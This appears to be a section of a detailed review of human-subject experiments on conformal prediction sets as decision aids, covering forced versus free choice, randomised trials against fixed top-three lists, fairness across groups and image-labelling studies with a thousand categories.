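Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez measure the cost of the search by its *regret*, the expected number of correct answers lost by not using the best cut-off from the beginning. For m cut-offs and t answers, in a search planned to last at most T answers, they compare two upper bounds, which leave out constant factors:

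- ordinary algorithms: √(m · t · log T)
- with counterfactual monotonicity: √(log m · t · log T)

With m = 120 cut-offs, ln m is about 4.8, so the bound falls to about a fifth. With 1,200 cut-offs, it would fall to less than a thirteenth.

They then replayed the search on the answers they had collected, thirty times over 1,080 photographs. The algorithms that used counterfactual monotonicity had the lowest regret and also beat versions that drew only conclusions that need no assumption. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez take this as a sign that the assumption holds at least approximately.

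That evidence is indirect, because a search can find a good cut-off even when some of its conclusions are wrong. The researchers' robustness test shows this. For each photograph, they shuffled the right and wrong answers among the sets that contained the true label, so that short sets no longer had any advantage. Even when they did this for every photograph, their best algorithm chose a cut-off whose accuracy was only 3.8% below that of the best cut-off. Like the earlier test of the choice formula, the shuffling only makes length irrelevant on average. It does not test the case where people consistently do worse with shorter sets.

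The method also requires the true label after each answer. This is easy to provide with labelled photographs, but in a clinic the true diagnosis may take months to emerge or may never be known.

### Forced choice against free choice

Under free choice, the questionnaire listed the labels in the set and an "Other" option, which let participants pick any other label. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez encouraged participants to choose from the set but did not require it. A participant who saw a dog and was offered only "cat" and "bear" could still answer correctly, so one would expect free choice to do better.

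Participants were more accurate when they had to choose from the set, at every value of alpha that gave competitive results. At very high values, accuracy in both versions approaches that of people working alone, because more sets are empty and participants see all sixteen labels whenever a set is empty.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot the highest accuracy but do not state its value. Gomez Rodriguez's lecture slides, *Improving Decision Making with Machine Learning, Provably*, show the same curves on an axis marked from 0.750 to 0.875 in steps of 0.025. The next mark would presumably have been 0.900, with the peak below it. If so, the best forced-choice system improved on people working alone by less than 14 percentage points, and on the classifier working alone by at most slightly more than 5. In the simulations, the choice formula gave a higher accuracy, 0.919, with the same classifier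 and level of distortion.

Using the formula to search for the cut-off, alpha, also gave a worse result. Participants were less accurate at that value than at the one found from their answers.

Free choice did worse because participants often chose a label outside a set that contained the right answer. In the earlier example with 90% coverage, free choice raised the expert's accuracy by three percentage points through the sets that lacked the true label. But sets that contain the true label are nine times as common, and she loses the same three points if she chooses a label outside one in thirty of them when she would otherwise have chosen correctly. Free choice therefore improves accuracy only if participants are very good at recognising when a set lacks the true label.

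When participants could choose labels outside the set, they sometimes found the true label even though the set lacked it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that this consistently happened less often than participants answering wrongly when the set contained the true label.

This count of lost cases is too broad if it includes people who chose a wrong label from within the set, because people also make that mistake under forced choice. In the notes to their public code, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez describe a narrower count of only the answers outside a set that contained the true label. Even that would somewhat overstate the harm, since some of the people who answered outside the set would have chosen wrongly within it. The accuracy curves avoid this problem because they compare the two versions directly, and they also show higher accuracy under forced choice.

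### Would forced choice work for professionals?

The participants had good reason to follow the classifier, because it was more accurate than they were. When a participant disagreed with a set, the set was usually right. A specialist who is better than the classifier, or who knows which kinds of cases it gets wrong, might correct more errors than she introduces by choosing a label outside the set. It is not yet known whether specialists can do this, because the experiment tested only crowd workers on pictures of familiar things. It cost £7,150, and a study of the same size with doctors would cost far more.

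Little depended on the answers either. Prolific workers earned £9 an hour, and a wrong label for a blurred picture of a truck harmed nobody. A doctor, by contrast, is responsible for her diagnosis. Under forced choice, she would sometimes have to record a diagnosis she believes is wrong, and she might have to justify it to the patient or to a court. She might also refuse to use such a system, however accurate it was in an experiment.

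The experiment also never exposed participants to a classifier that had stopped working properly. The calibration and test photographs came from the same collection, with the same kind of distortion, so the coverage could be expected to hold. If the camera changed and coverage fell from 95% to 70%, accuracy under forced choice could be at most 70%, which is below the 76% that these participants reached alone. Users would see no warning, and whoever runs the system would find the problem harder to notice, because every recorded answer would still be one of the labels the system had offered. Under free choice, more and more people would pick "Other", which would be an early sign that something was wrong.

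Straitouri and colleagues answered part of this objection in a footnote to the paper that introduced the system. They point out that experts already use systems that restrict their choices in normal operation, such as those that stop pilots from taking certain actions. They add that experts could still be allowed to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

A switch would help with large, obvious failures, such as a classifier that offers "oven" and "knife" for one animal after another. It would help less if coverage slipped from 95% to 85%, because the expert would have to notice that the sets were wrong somewhat more often than before. The case for forced choice was that people are poor at judging when to trust the system, and a switch brings back part of that judgement. But the expert would only have to decide occasionally whether the system as a whole is working, instead of judging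 every set. Neither version of the experiment included a switch, so how well people would use one is unknown.

The system could also decide when to show a set at all. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reuses people's answers to the ImageNet16H photographs to learn when showing a set is worthwhile. For each photograph, it compares the errors people made without a set with the errors they made when they saw one, at alpha values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. People then work unaided when a set is more likely to mislead than to help.

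### Forced choice in a series of decisions

Labelling a photograph is a single decision with one right answer, but in the wildfire game mentioned earlier, each decision affects the next. Straitouri and colleagues used the game to test forced choice. The map is a ten-by-ten grid of tiles. At every step, burning tiles can set fire to their neighbours, and the player puts out one burning tile. Tiles with more trees catch fire more easily, and a tile left burning burns out after three steps. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is over.

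The AI agent scores each burning tile, and the system greys out any tile that scores more than the chosen margin below the best one. Each participant completed a short tutorial and played ten games, and the top tenth earned double pay.

The best margins were around 0.1, which restricts players to tiles whose scores are within about a tenth of the gap between the best and worst tiles on the map. The agent alone did far better than the participants alone, so most of the 30% improvement over unaided play came from the agent. The players' choices added only the 2% lead over the agent. The photograph experiment has a similar pattern, in which the classifier did much better than the participants and letting them choose added at most a modest gain.

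The lead over the agent was statistically significant, but it may be somewhat inflated. Straitouri and colleagues tried dozens of margins and reported the lead for the ones that did best, and the best of many results is usually partly due to luck. They also acknowledge that a single toy game is limited evidence about real emergencies, and that adjusting the margin to each situation might work better than fixing it for the whole game.

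The game also does not show whether the restriction itself was necessary. Players either had to choose from the narrowed set or, at the widest margin, saw every burning tile with no sign of which ones the agent preferred. No group saw the agent's preferred tiles while remaining free to choose others, so the evidence that forced choice works better than free choice still comes from the photograph experiment.

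## Sets that vary in size against fixed lists of three: a randomised trial

In the simulations by Straitouri and colleagues, sets of varying length led to more correct answers than the best fixed-length list. Cresswell and colleagues tested whether this also holds for people. They randomly assigned 450 Prolific workers to one of three classification tasks and one of three conditions: no help, the classifier's top three labels for every case, or a conformal set whose length depended on the case. All participants were free to choose any label.

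### Three tasks with matched coverage

The three tasks needed fluent English but no special training. In the first, participants saw a photograph for 0.22 seconds and then named the household object in it. The photographs came from ObjectNet, a collection of pictures taken from awkward angles. In the second, participants chose the emotion that a Reddit comment expressed. In the third, they read a sentence from Wikipedia with one name highlighted and decided what kind of thing the name referred to, such as a politician, a sports team or a body of water.

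The list of three and the conformal set had to contain the true label about equally often, or any difference in accuracy might simply reflect coverage. Cresswell and colleagues therefore measured how often the top three labels missed the true one on calibration cases, which was 6.5% of the time for photographs, 8.5% for emotions and 2.1% for names. They then used these figures as the error level, alpha, for the conformal sets, which they built with RAPS. On the test cases, the classifiers and sets performed as follows:

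| Task | Possible labels | Top label right | Coverage of three labels | Coverage of conformal sets | Average labels in conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 20 | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

The match was not perfect, but the conformal sets had the lower coverage on every task, so coverage cannot explain an advantage for them.

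Each of the nine combinations of task and help had 50 participants. After 20 practice cases, they answered 50 more, or 100 in the photograph task. They saw the correct answer after each one and earned a bonus for accuracy. The screen always listed every possible label. Participants given help also saw the suggested labels and the coverage, but not the probabilities or which label the classifier ranked first.

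In the emotion task, the words "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" appeared before the suggestions. This wording presents an average across comments as the probability for a single comment, which is the misreading that Hullman and colleagues criticise. Participants had no reason to think that a set of one label and a set of five might differ in reliability.

### Higher accuracy on all three tasks

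Participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels on every task. The table gives the p-value for each comparison and the effect size, d, which is the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants:

| Comparison | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels against no help | p = 0.1, d = 0.3 | p < 0.001, d = 0.8 | p = 0.003, d = 0.6 |
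| Conformal sets against no help | p < 0.001, d = 0.8 | p < 0.001, d = 1.0 | p < 0.001, d = 1.0 |
| Conformal sets against three labels | p = 0.01, d = 0.5 | p = 0.02, d = 0.4 | p < 0.001, d = 0.7 |

On the emotion task, the effect of 0.4 corresponds to 59.1% correct answers with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction, and a p-value of 0.02 is modest evidence on its own. The evidence is stronger because three tasks, each with different participants, gave the same result.

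The study departed from its registered plan in two ways. Cresswell and colleagues had planned an analysis of variance, which tests whether any of the three averages differ, but instead compared the groups in pairs with Welch's t-test, a reasonable choice for a question about pairs. They also replaced a planned dataset of Twitter messages with the Wikipedia sentences because many of the messages were not in English. They made this change while preparing the data, before they could know the result, but the replacement dataset did produce the largest advantage for conformal sets.

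Conformal sets clearly saved time only on the name task, where participants who had them were faster than both other groups (d = 0.9 in each comparison). On the photograph task, participants with these sets were also the fastest on average, but the differences could be due to chance. On the emotion task, people without help were the fastest. A set reduces the number of likely answers, but participants need time to read it and compare it with their own impressions.

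### Where the gain arose

Participants shown conformal sets were most accurate when the set contained a single label, and their lead over the other two groups was also largest on these cases. Part of that accuracy came from the cases being easy, since people without help also did better on them. But a single label still helped more than a list of three on the same cases.

A fixed list of three labels gives participants little help with easy cases. Even when the classifier assigns a very high probability to "candle", the list includes two other labels and doesn't show which of the three is most probable. A set that varies in size can contain only "candle", so participants can see which label the classifier ranks highest.

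Cresswell and colleagues attribute the gain to conformal sets being smaller on average and to longer sets indicating more uncertainty. The trial did not separate these two effects. Another experiment could do so by comparing conformal sets with lists of the same average length whose size was unrelated to the difficulty of the case.

The gain may also come simply from singletons revealing the classifier's top label, which lists of three never do. A single prediction always reveals it, but no group in the trial saw single predictions, so the results give no evidence that sets are better than one label. On the emotion task, always accepting the top label would have given 67.2% accuracy, eight points higher than participants achieved with conformal sets. Cresswell and colleagues mention an earlier study by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller that did compare sets with top labels, but its experimenters picked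 images where the top label was wrong or the sets were small, so the coverage guarantee did not apply.

Cresswell and colleagues ran two follow-up tests, each with 50 new participants per group, to see how the gain depends on the sets. In one, they kept the emotion classifier but tuned the conformal method less well, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 labels at the same target coverage. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, still above the 55.4% with lists of three. Participants did about as well as before at any given set size, but they saw fewer sets with only one label.

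This fits the explanation, but the evidence is weak. The drop of 2.2 points is about 1.2 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The participants with larger sets also joined after the main trial and were not part of its random assignment.

The other follow-up replaced the photograph classifier, which was right 83.3% of the time, with one that was right 61.1% of the time. Participants gained much more from the better classifier when they saw conformal sets than when they saw lists of three. With the better classifier, coverage rose by a similar amount for both kinds of help, as did the share of answers that participants took from the suggestions. But the better classifier also produced many more singletons among the conformal sets, while the lists always had three labels, regardless of the classifier's confidence. A better classifier therefore helps users of fixed-length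 lists mainly through higher coverage, while it also gives users of conformal sets fewer labels to choose between.

### How often people chose from the set

Cresswell and colleagues call the share of answers that participants took from the suggested labels the *adoption rate*. With conformal sets, it was close to the coverage on the screen:

| Task | Stated coverage | Adoption of three labels | Adoption of conformal sets |
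|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 99% | 99% |

They suggest that sets of varying length may show people more clearly when to trust the classifier, but the differences are small and have other possible explanations. Three labels are more likely than one or two to include the answer the participant would have given anyway. On the emotion task, the lists of three also contained the true label in 94.4% of the test cases, so participants used the lists about as often as the lists were right.

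An adoption rate that matches coverage does not show that people reject the sets that lack the true label. Someone who ignored a random 8% of the emotion sets would match the 92% coverage, but more than nine in ten of the sets she ignored would have contained the true label.

Forced choice could have made only a limited difference in this trial, because just 8% of answers on the emotion task and 1% on the name task came from outside the conformal set. Most of the errors on the emotion task must therefore have been wrong choices within the set, which forced choice does not prevent. In the experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, by contrast, participants lost accuracy under free choice because they often answered outside sets that contained the true label.

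### When the classifier is better than the person, or worse

On the photograph task, all three groups of participants were more accurate than the classifier alone. On the other two tasks, the classifier alone was more accurate than every group, including those it helped. One reason may be that the emotion and name classifiers had learned from examples in the same collections as the test cases, and so had picked up the annotators' labelling habits. People can disagree about whether a Reddit comment expresses approval or admiration, and a classifier trained on thousands of the annotators' decisions has an advantage in guessing which they chose. The photograph classifier had not been trained on ObjectNet.

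Accuracy also varied between objects, and more for the classifier than for people. Participants with conformal sets tended to do worse than those without help on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, where the classifier was weak. On backpacks, books, candles and sandals, the classifier was stronger than the participants, and people with sets sometimes beat both the classifier and the unaided group. The average gain therefore includes losses on some objects, which would matter more if the classifier were weak on a group of people, such as older patients, instead of a kind of object.

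### A second trial: who benefits from the sets?

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, examined this in another pre-registered trial, with 600 participants and 30,000 answers. They compared groups of the people being classified, not groups of participants. In the first task, participants saw a photograph of a person for one second and named the person's occupation. In the second, they named a person's occupation from a short biography. In the third, they listened to actors and identified the emotion. The researchers grouped the people being classified by apparent age in the first task and by gender in the other two.

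Many researchers have treated equal coverage between groups as the standard of fairness for prediction sets. A common remedy for unequal coverage is to calibrate separately for each group, which gives each its own cut-off. The trial compared four arms, each with 50 participants per task: no help, conformal sets with one cut-off for everyone, conformal sets with a separate cut-off for each group, and "average-k" sets, which use a probability cut-off chosen to fix the average number of labels. The target coverage was 90% for all the sets.

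To measure how much a group benefited, Cresswell and colleagues used the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. They estimated how much each kind of set multiplied these odds compared with no help, allowing for the difficulty of the case. With separate cut-offs, the sets multiplied the odds by 1.37 for photographs of younger people and by 0.91 for photographs of older people. The ratio of the two is 1.51, and a ratio of 1 would mean that both groups benefited equally. The table gives the largest gap between any two groups:

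| Task | Kind of set | Gap in coverage (points) | Gap in average labels | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | One cut-off | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Separate cut-offs | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | One cut-off | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Separate cut-offs | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices | One cut-off | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
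| | Separate cut-offs | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

On all three tasks, separate cut-offs reduced the gap in coverage but made participants' benefits more unequal. On the voice task, sets with one cut-off helped equally with women's and men's voices, although the classifier's accuracy differed by 7.8 points between them. With separate cut-offs, the odds rose by 43% for women's voices and 12% for men's.

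### Why equal coverage can widen the gap

If a classifier is less accurate on one group than another, a single cut-off usually gives that group lower coverage. To raise that coverage, the system has to add labels to the group's sets. It also removes labels from the other group's sets, because their coverage was above the target. Participants then have more labels to choose between in the cases they already found harder.

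An invented example shows how this can lower accuracy for the group whose coverage rises. It ignores correct answers from outside the set, so accuracy is coverage times the share of correct picks:

| Rule | Group | Average labels | Coverage | Correct picks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | Easy | 1.5 | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| | Hard | 2.5 | 85% | 76% | 64.6% |
| Equal coverage | Easy | 1.2 | 90% | 96% | 86.4% |
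| | Hard | 3.2 | 90% | 68% | 61.2% |
| Equal size | Easy | 2.0 | 98% | 85% | 83.3% |
| | Hard | 2.0 | 79% | 82% | 64.8% |

Equal coverage widens the accuracy gap from 20.9 to 25.2 points. It would have helped the hard group if correct picks had stayed above about 72%, so the result depends on how quickly people's picks get worse as sets grow.

Cresswell and colleagues propose equalising either the average set size across groups or how often each group gets a single-label set. In their data, differences in these two measures were associated with unequal benefits, while differences in coverage and adoption were not.

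The table of results supports this proposal less firmly than its wording suggests. On the biography task, average-k sets were almost exactly the same size for women and men, yet the benefits were as unequal as with separate cut-offs. On the photograph task, average-k sets differed more in size between groups than sets with one cut-off, but their effect was more equal. Set size may explain why separate cut-offs did badly, but it doesn't explain the differences between the other two methods. The trial also had no arm that equalised set sizes between groups, so the proposal rests on a correlation.

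The ratios are also noisy. Cresswell and colleagues report them without testing whether 1.51 differs from 1.26. Older people appeared in 91 of the 1,400 test photographs, which would give only about 160 answers in each arm. Because the measure takes the largest ratio between any two groups, chance alone pushes it above 1, especially with four age groups. Separate cut-offs had a less equal effect than one cut-off on all three tasks, which makes that finding more credible than any single ratio.

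### Equal set size and its critics

Liu, Yu and colleagues, including Cresswell, tested more methods in *Beyond Procedure* (2026) by replacing the participants with language models. They first compared the models' results with the human data. Separate cut-offs were less fair in both, but the size of the effect differed. On the voice task, one group's benefit exceeded the other's by 28% with people and by 79% with the language model. On the biography task, the models' figures for one cut-off and for separate ones were close (6.9% and 8.1%), whereas the human figures were 12% and 33%. The models are therefore a rough guide to which methods are worth testing with people.

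Across four tasks, methods with smaller gaps in set size tended to give more equal benefits, while those with smaller gaps in coverage tended to give less equal ones. Each trend line is based on only five methods. Liu and colleagues recommend sorting the labels into clusters of similar difficulty and setting a cut-off for each cluster, without using group membership. This often narrowed the gap in set size while keeping the sets useful. Another method was fairer on two of the tasks, but its sets were larger and improved accuracy less. Usefulness has to count alongside fairness, because a set that contained every label would help nobody and so would be perfectly fair by this measure. In the invented example, too, making the sets equal in size narrows the gap mostly by making the easy group's results worse.

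A designer generally cannot give every group both equal coverage and equal set sizes. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, prove that, under mild conditions, equal coverage leaves set sizes unequal when the groups that need a looser cut-off already have larger sets. If the designer then gives every group the same average size, somewhere between the sizes they had, coverage rises above the target for the easy groups and falls below it for the hard ones. The conflict is serious only when the groups differ a lot. They found that equalising set size moved coverage by less than 0.2 percentage points for a classifier of biographies, whose sets averaged about 1.02 labels, and by about 2 points for the photographs grouped by age.

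Which kind of equality is fairer also depends on what people can do with a set. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, describe a plant enthusiast who cannot name a species unaided but can recognise it by comparing her plant with pictures of each candidate. If she never makes a mistake in comparing them, her accuracy equals the coverage. A longer set then takes her more time but doesn't make her less accurate, and equal coverage gives equal accuracy. Shortening the sets for rare plants would make her miss more of them, and these may be the endangered species that botanists most want to find. Participants who saw a photograph for one second could not check the labels this way, which may be why set size affected them so much.

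Tasar (2025), in *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off*, considers systems that accept single-label sets automatically and refer every other case to a person. In simulations on six datasets with two possible labels, using a separate cut-off for each group reduced the average coverage gap between groups by 26% but increased the gap in referral rates by 143%. The referral result is more consistent, since that gap grew on all six datasets. The coverage gap also grew on three, and a simple average of the six reported coverage gaps fell by only about 6%.

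More referrals can help if a person catches errors that the classifier would have made, but they can also leave an applicant waiting weeks for a loan decision. Tasar also simulated reviewers who were right 85% of the time for the group they saw more often and 95% of the time for the other. In that simulation, separate cut-offs multiplied the gap in final accuracy between the groups by up to 2.2.

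Some groups may need larger sets because their cases contain less information, as with the botanist's blurred flower. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses classical results linking uncertainty to error rates to explain when large sets may be unavoidable. A shorter set would then hide the difficulty from the person deciding.

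## One label, ten labels or a set: labelling images with a thousand categories

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) compared sets with single predictions, which the trial against fixed lists of three did not do. It tested 30 Prolific workers on 18 photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with a hundred categories. Half saw the classifier's top label beside each photograph, and the other half saw a RAPS set with 90% target coverage. Both groups were right 76% of the time.

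Participants with sets nevertheless liked the help more. On a ten-point scale, they rated their trust in the classifier at 8.00, compared with 5.87 in the other group, and its usefulness at 6.94, compared with 5.43. The two groups found the help about equally useful on the easiest photographs, where the sets were short.

With 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of several points in accuracy. The choice of photographs also favoured the sets, which contained the true label for all 18, while the top label was wrong for six. Participants with sets still missed the true label in about a quarter of cases. Those with a single prediction were just as accurate, even though they had to find the right label themselves for a third of the photographs. Only the ratings improved with sets in this comparison, although Babbar and colleagues conclude in their abstract that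 sets improve performance over a single prediction.

### Handing some cases to the person

Sets can also become too long to be useful. On CIFAR-100, APS gave more than 15 labels for a fifth of the photographs. Babbar and colleagues therefore let the system leave some cases to the person and show no labels. They train the classifier with an extra output for handing a case over, using examples of what people get right and wrong, and then calibrate only on the cases the system keeps. The classifier tends to give the true label a higher probability in these cases, so the cut-off becomes stricter and the sets become shorter, while the target coverage for these cases stays the same.

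In the earlier example with nine calibration scores and alpha at 0.2, a label needed a probability of at least 0.45 to enter the set. If the system hands over the two cases with the worst scores, seven remain, the cut-off falls from 0.55 to 0.40, and a label needs a probability of at least 0.60. In practice the true labels are unknown, so the system has to estimate which cases have the worst scores. On CIFAR-100, handing over 20% of the photographs shortened the average RAPS set from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

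In a second experiment, 60 participants labelled 15 photographs with either ordinary sets or this system. For a photograph of a cockroach, the system suggested only "cockroach", while the ordinary set also included "spider", "rocket", "lizard" and "otter". Accuracy was 76% with the system and 67% with ordinary sets. But the researchers had picked 12 photographs for which the system's shorter set still contained the true label, and three that the system handed over, for which the ordinary set lacked it. The experiment therefore left out cases where the system removes the true label or withholds a set that contains it, both of which would happen in real use.

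One of the three misleading sets, shown with a picture of a forest, suggested "willow tree", "snake", "ray", "crocodile" and "lizard". Across the three photographs with misleading sets, 93% of the answers were wrong labels taken from the set. The group averages imply that participants without suggestions labelled these photographs correctly a quarter to a third of the time.

### Four displays and a thousand labels

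Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, ran a much larger comparison. They recruited 600 Prolific workers, 599 of whom gave valid responses, and divided them among four displays:

- no help
- the classifier's top label, with its probability
- the top ten labels, with their probabilities
- a RAPS set with 95% target coverage, ordered from most to least probable but without the probabilities

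Each participant labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet, which has a thousand labels. That is too many to read through, so participants could search by typing a word or browse a tree of categories, and could point at any label to see an example picture. They were free to choose any label, and earned $4 for taking part plus 25 cents for each correct answer.

The researchers drew the 16 photographs from a pool of 80. Four were normal, and the other 12 had been corrupted with heavy artificial blur, snow or frost to test the effect of shifted data. Half of the 16 were easy for the classifier and half were hard, and the researchers balanced smaller and larger label sets within each half.

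The table gives the share of correct answers. The last column reflects the mix that participants saw, with three corrupted photographs for every normal one:

| Display | Normal | Corrupted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 53% | 38% | 41% |
| One label | 74% | 59% | 63% |
| Ten labels | 76% | 59% | 64% |
| Set | 73% | 63% | 66% |
| Classifier alone | 73% | 52% | 57% |

All three kinds of help were much better than none, and the differences between them were small. Sets did best overall because of the corrupted photographs. By these rounded figures, sets would do as well as one label if a fifth of the photographs were corrupted, and as well as ten labels if a little over two fifths were. These results give a company no reason to prefer sets if nearly all its photographs are normal.

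At the end, participants said how much they would pay to keep the same display for another round, in which they could again earn up to $8. On average, they offered $1.70 for one label, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for a set. Zhang and colleagues found that all three groups offered about 80 to 96 cents more than the extra money they had earned compared with the group without help, and the differences between the three groups could be due to chance. In Babbar and colleagues' study, participants rated sets as more useful although the sets did not make them more accurate. Here, participants with sets did slightly better but did not offer clearly more. Neither result suggests that users can tell which display helps them most.

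### When one label wins and when a set wins

The averages hide large differences between kinds of photographs. In this table, the number in brackets is how often the display contained the true label:

| Photographs | Average set size | One label | Ten labels | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, normal, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Easy, corrupted | 17 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
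| Hard, corrupted, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Hard, corrupted, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

One label did best on easy corrupted photographs, where that label was always right. Sets also had no advantage over one label or ten on easy normal photographs. Sets did best on hard photographs, although their lead on the normal ones is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

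Much of this pattern follows from how Zhang and colleagues defined difficulty. They called a photograph easy if the classifier's loss on it was at most 0.72, meaning it gave the true label a probability of at least about 0.49. A label with that much probability is nearly always the top one, so sorting photographs this way is close to sorting them by whether the single prediction is right. A single prediction will therefore do well on the easy photographs and badly on the hard ones. Someone labelling new photographs can't sort them this way, because it requires the true label.

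The mix of easy and hard photographs also differs from what a user would normally see. In the full collection of normal photographs, more than half of the sets contained at most one label, but in the experiment, half of the normal photographs had larger sets. Participants therefore saw fewer single-label sets than they would in ordinary use, and Cresswell and colleagues found the greatest benefit with those sets.

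### Very large sets

On hard normal photographs, accuracy with sets fell from 74.2% when the sets were smaller to 52.8% when they were larger, averaging about 51 labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reading through a long set is mentally tiring. That is plausible, but the photographs with larger sets were also harder. When participants without help got these photographs wrong, their answers were on average 3.8 steps from the correct label in the tree of categories, compared with 2.4 steps for the photographs with smaller sets. The experiment did not show the same photograph with sets of different lengths, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

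On hard corrupted photographs, smaller sets raised people's accuracy from 23.6% without help to 45.1%, but larger sets did not raise it (52.2% without help and 51.1% with it). Comparing only the accuracies with help would hide this difference, because the photographs with larger sets were much easier for people, though not for the classifier. Each group contained only ten photographs, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

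How much a set of 91 labels can help depends on how a person uses it. Ding and colleagues simulate two extreme users: one who always recognises the true label if the set contains it, like the plant enthusiast, and one who picks a label from the set at random. With 90% coverage and 91 labels, the first would be right 90% of the time and the second about 1%. Zhang and colleagues' participants were right 51% of the time and were no more accurate than people who saw no set. They could have looked at an example picture for every suggestion, as the plant enthusiast does, but few people would look at 91 pictures for a possible reward of 25 cents.

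### Wrong suggestions and missed answers

*When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) gives one argument for showing a set, which is that a doctor who sees only one label may anchor too heavily on it. Results on the hard corrupted photographs give this some support. On images where the single prediction was wrong, participants who saw it were right 16.9% of the time, compared with 23.6% for those without help.

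However, showing ten labels could do more harm than showing one when the list rarely included the answer. On the hard corrupted photographs with larger sets, the top ten labels contained the answer only 20% of the time. Accuracy was 52.2% without help, 40.9% with one label and 30.1% with ten. One wrong label may be easier to reject than a list of ten, which usually includes something that looks plausible. Participants' descriptions of their strategies fit this explanation. About 60% of those with a single prediction mentioned using the tree of categories to look for a better match, but fewer than 30% in each of the other two groups did.

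A wrong label can also be a useful clue. On hard normal photographs with smaller sets, participants with one label were about as accurate as those without help, but their answers were closer to the correct label, an average of 1.8 steps away in the tree instead of 2.4. If the classifier suggests the wrong breed of dog, a participant still knows where in the tree to look.

Participants shown several labels were more likely to choose only from the display than those shown one. On normal photographs, 90% of participants with sets and 95% of those with ten labels took every answer from the display, compared with 39% of those with one label. On corrupted photographs, the shares were 48% with sets, 25% with ten labels and 3% with one label. Choosing from the display made sense when it contained the true label, but participants still had to recognise that label.

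Participants often failed to pick the true label even when it was shown to them. Zhang and colleagues report that when participants with sets answered wrongly, the true label was in the set 60% of the time, compared with 80% for those shown ten labels. The other results suggest that the share for sets was higher than 60%, at least on normal photographs. Participants with sets got 27% of these photographs wrong, but the set lacked the true label for only 5%. Even if they got all of that 5% wrong, the true label was in the set for about four fifths of their errors.

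Forced choice would not have prevented these errors, and restricting people to 91 labels still leaves them with nearly all of the work.

### Only some displays showed probabilities

Participants shown one label or ten also saw the classifier's probabilities, but those shown sets did not. The experiment therefore can't show how much of any difference between the groups comes from the choice of labels rather than the probabilities.

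The results for the easy corrupted photographs suggest that the probabilities shown with the ten labels mattered. Both the sets and the lists of ten always contained the true label, and for half of these photographs the sets averaged only five labels. Participants with sets still did worse than those with ten labels, by about the same margin whether the sets were smaller or larger. If the number of labels had been the main problem, participants should have done better with the shorter sets than with lists of ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities helped participants find the right label. A list that gives the top label 85% and the next one 3% is easy to use, however many labels follow.

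On hard photographs, the same probabilities may have misled people. A classifier can give a high probability to a wrong label, especially on corrupted images, and about half of the participants who said they trusted the list of ten gave special weight to high probabilities. The advantage of sets on these photographs may come partly from leaving out unreliable probabilities. An experiment to test this would need to show the same labels with and without probabilities, and preferably with probabilities corrected for overconfidence.

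### Why the sets still contained the answer

Corrupting the photographs broke the assumption behind the coverage guarantee, because the calibration photographs were all normal. The sets still contained the true label for 95% of the corrupted photographs in the experiment, while the single prediction was right for only about half.

The sets grew as the corruption made the classifier less sure, so their coverage fell much less than that of the one-label and ten-label lists, which can't grow. Among hard photographs, the median set had 15 labels for normal images and 63 for images blurred as if seen through rough glass.

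Growth made up for only part of the loss. Over the full collection, from which the experiment took a small selection, coverage varied with the type of corruption:

| Photographs | Top label right | Coverage of ten labels | Coverage of sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 98% | 96% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 52% | 81% | 91% |
| Snow | 51% | 79% | 86% |
| Frost | 43% | 70% | 76% |
| Zoom blur | 38% | 66% | 73% |
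| Glass blur | 29% | 55% | 72% |

Average coverage across the five corruptions is about 80%, so the sets missed the true label four times as often as the 95% target allows. The photographs in the experiment were more favourable to the sets, partly because half of them were easy ones for which the sets always contained the true label. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *conformal prediction and people*, explains that her team would have had to cherry-pick photographs heavily to reduce the sets' coverage as much as the single prediction's. She thinks the results apply best where people use conformal prediction because they expect it to cope better with unexpected changes, but doubts that they would have good grounds for this in practice.

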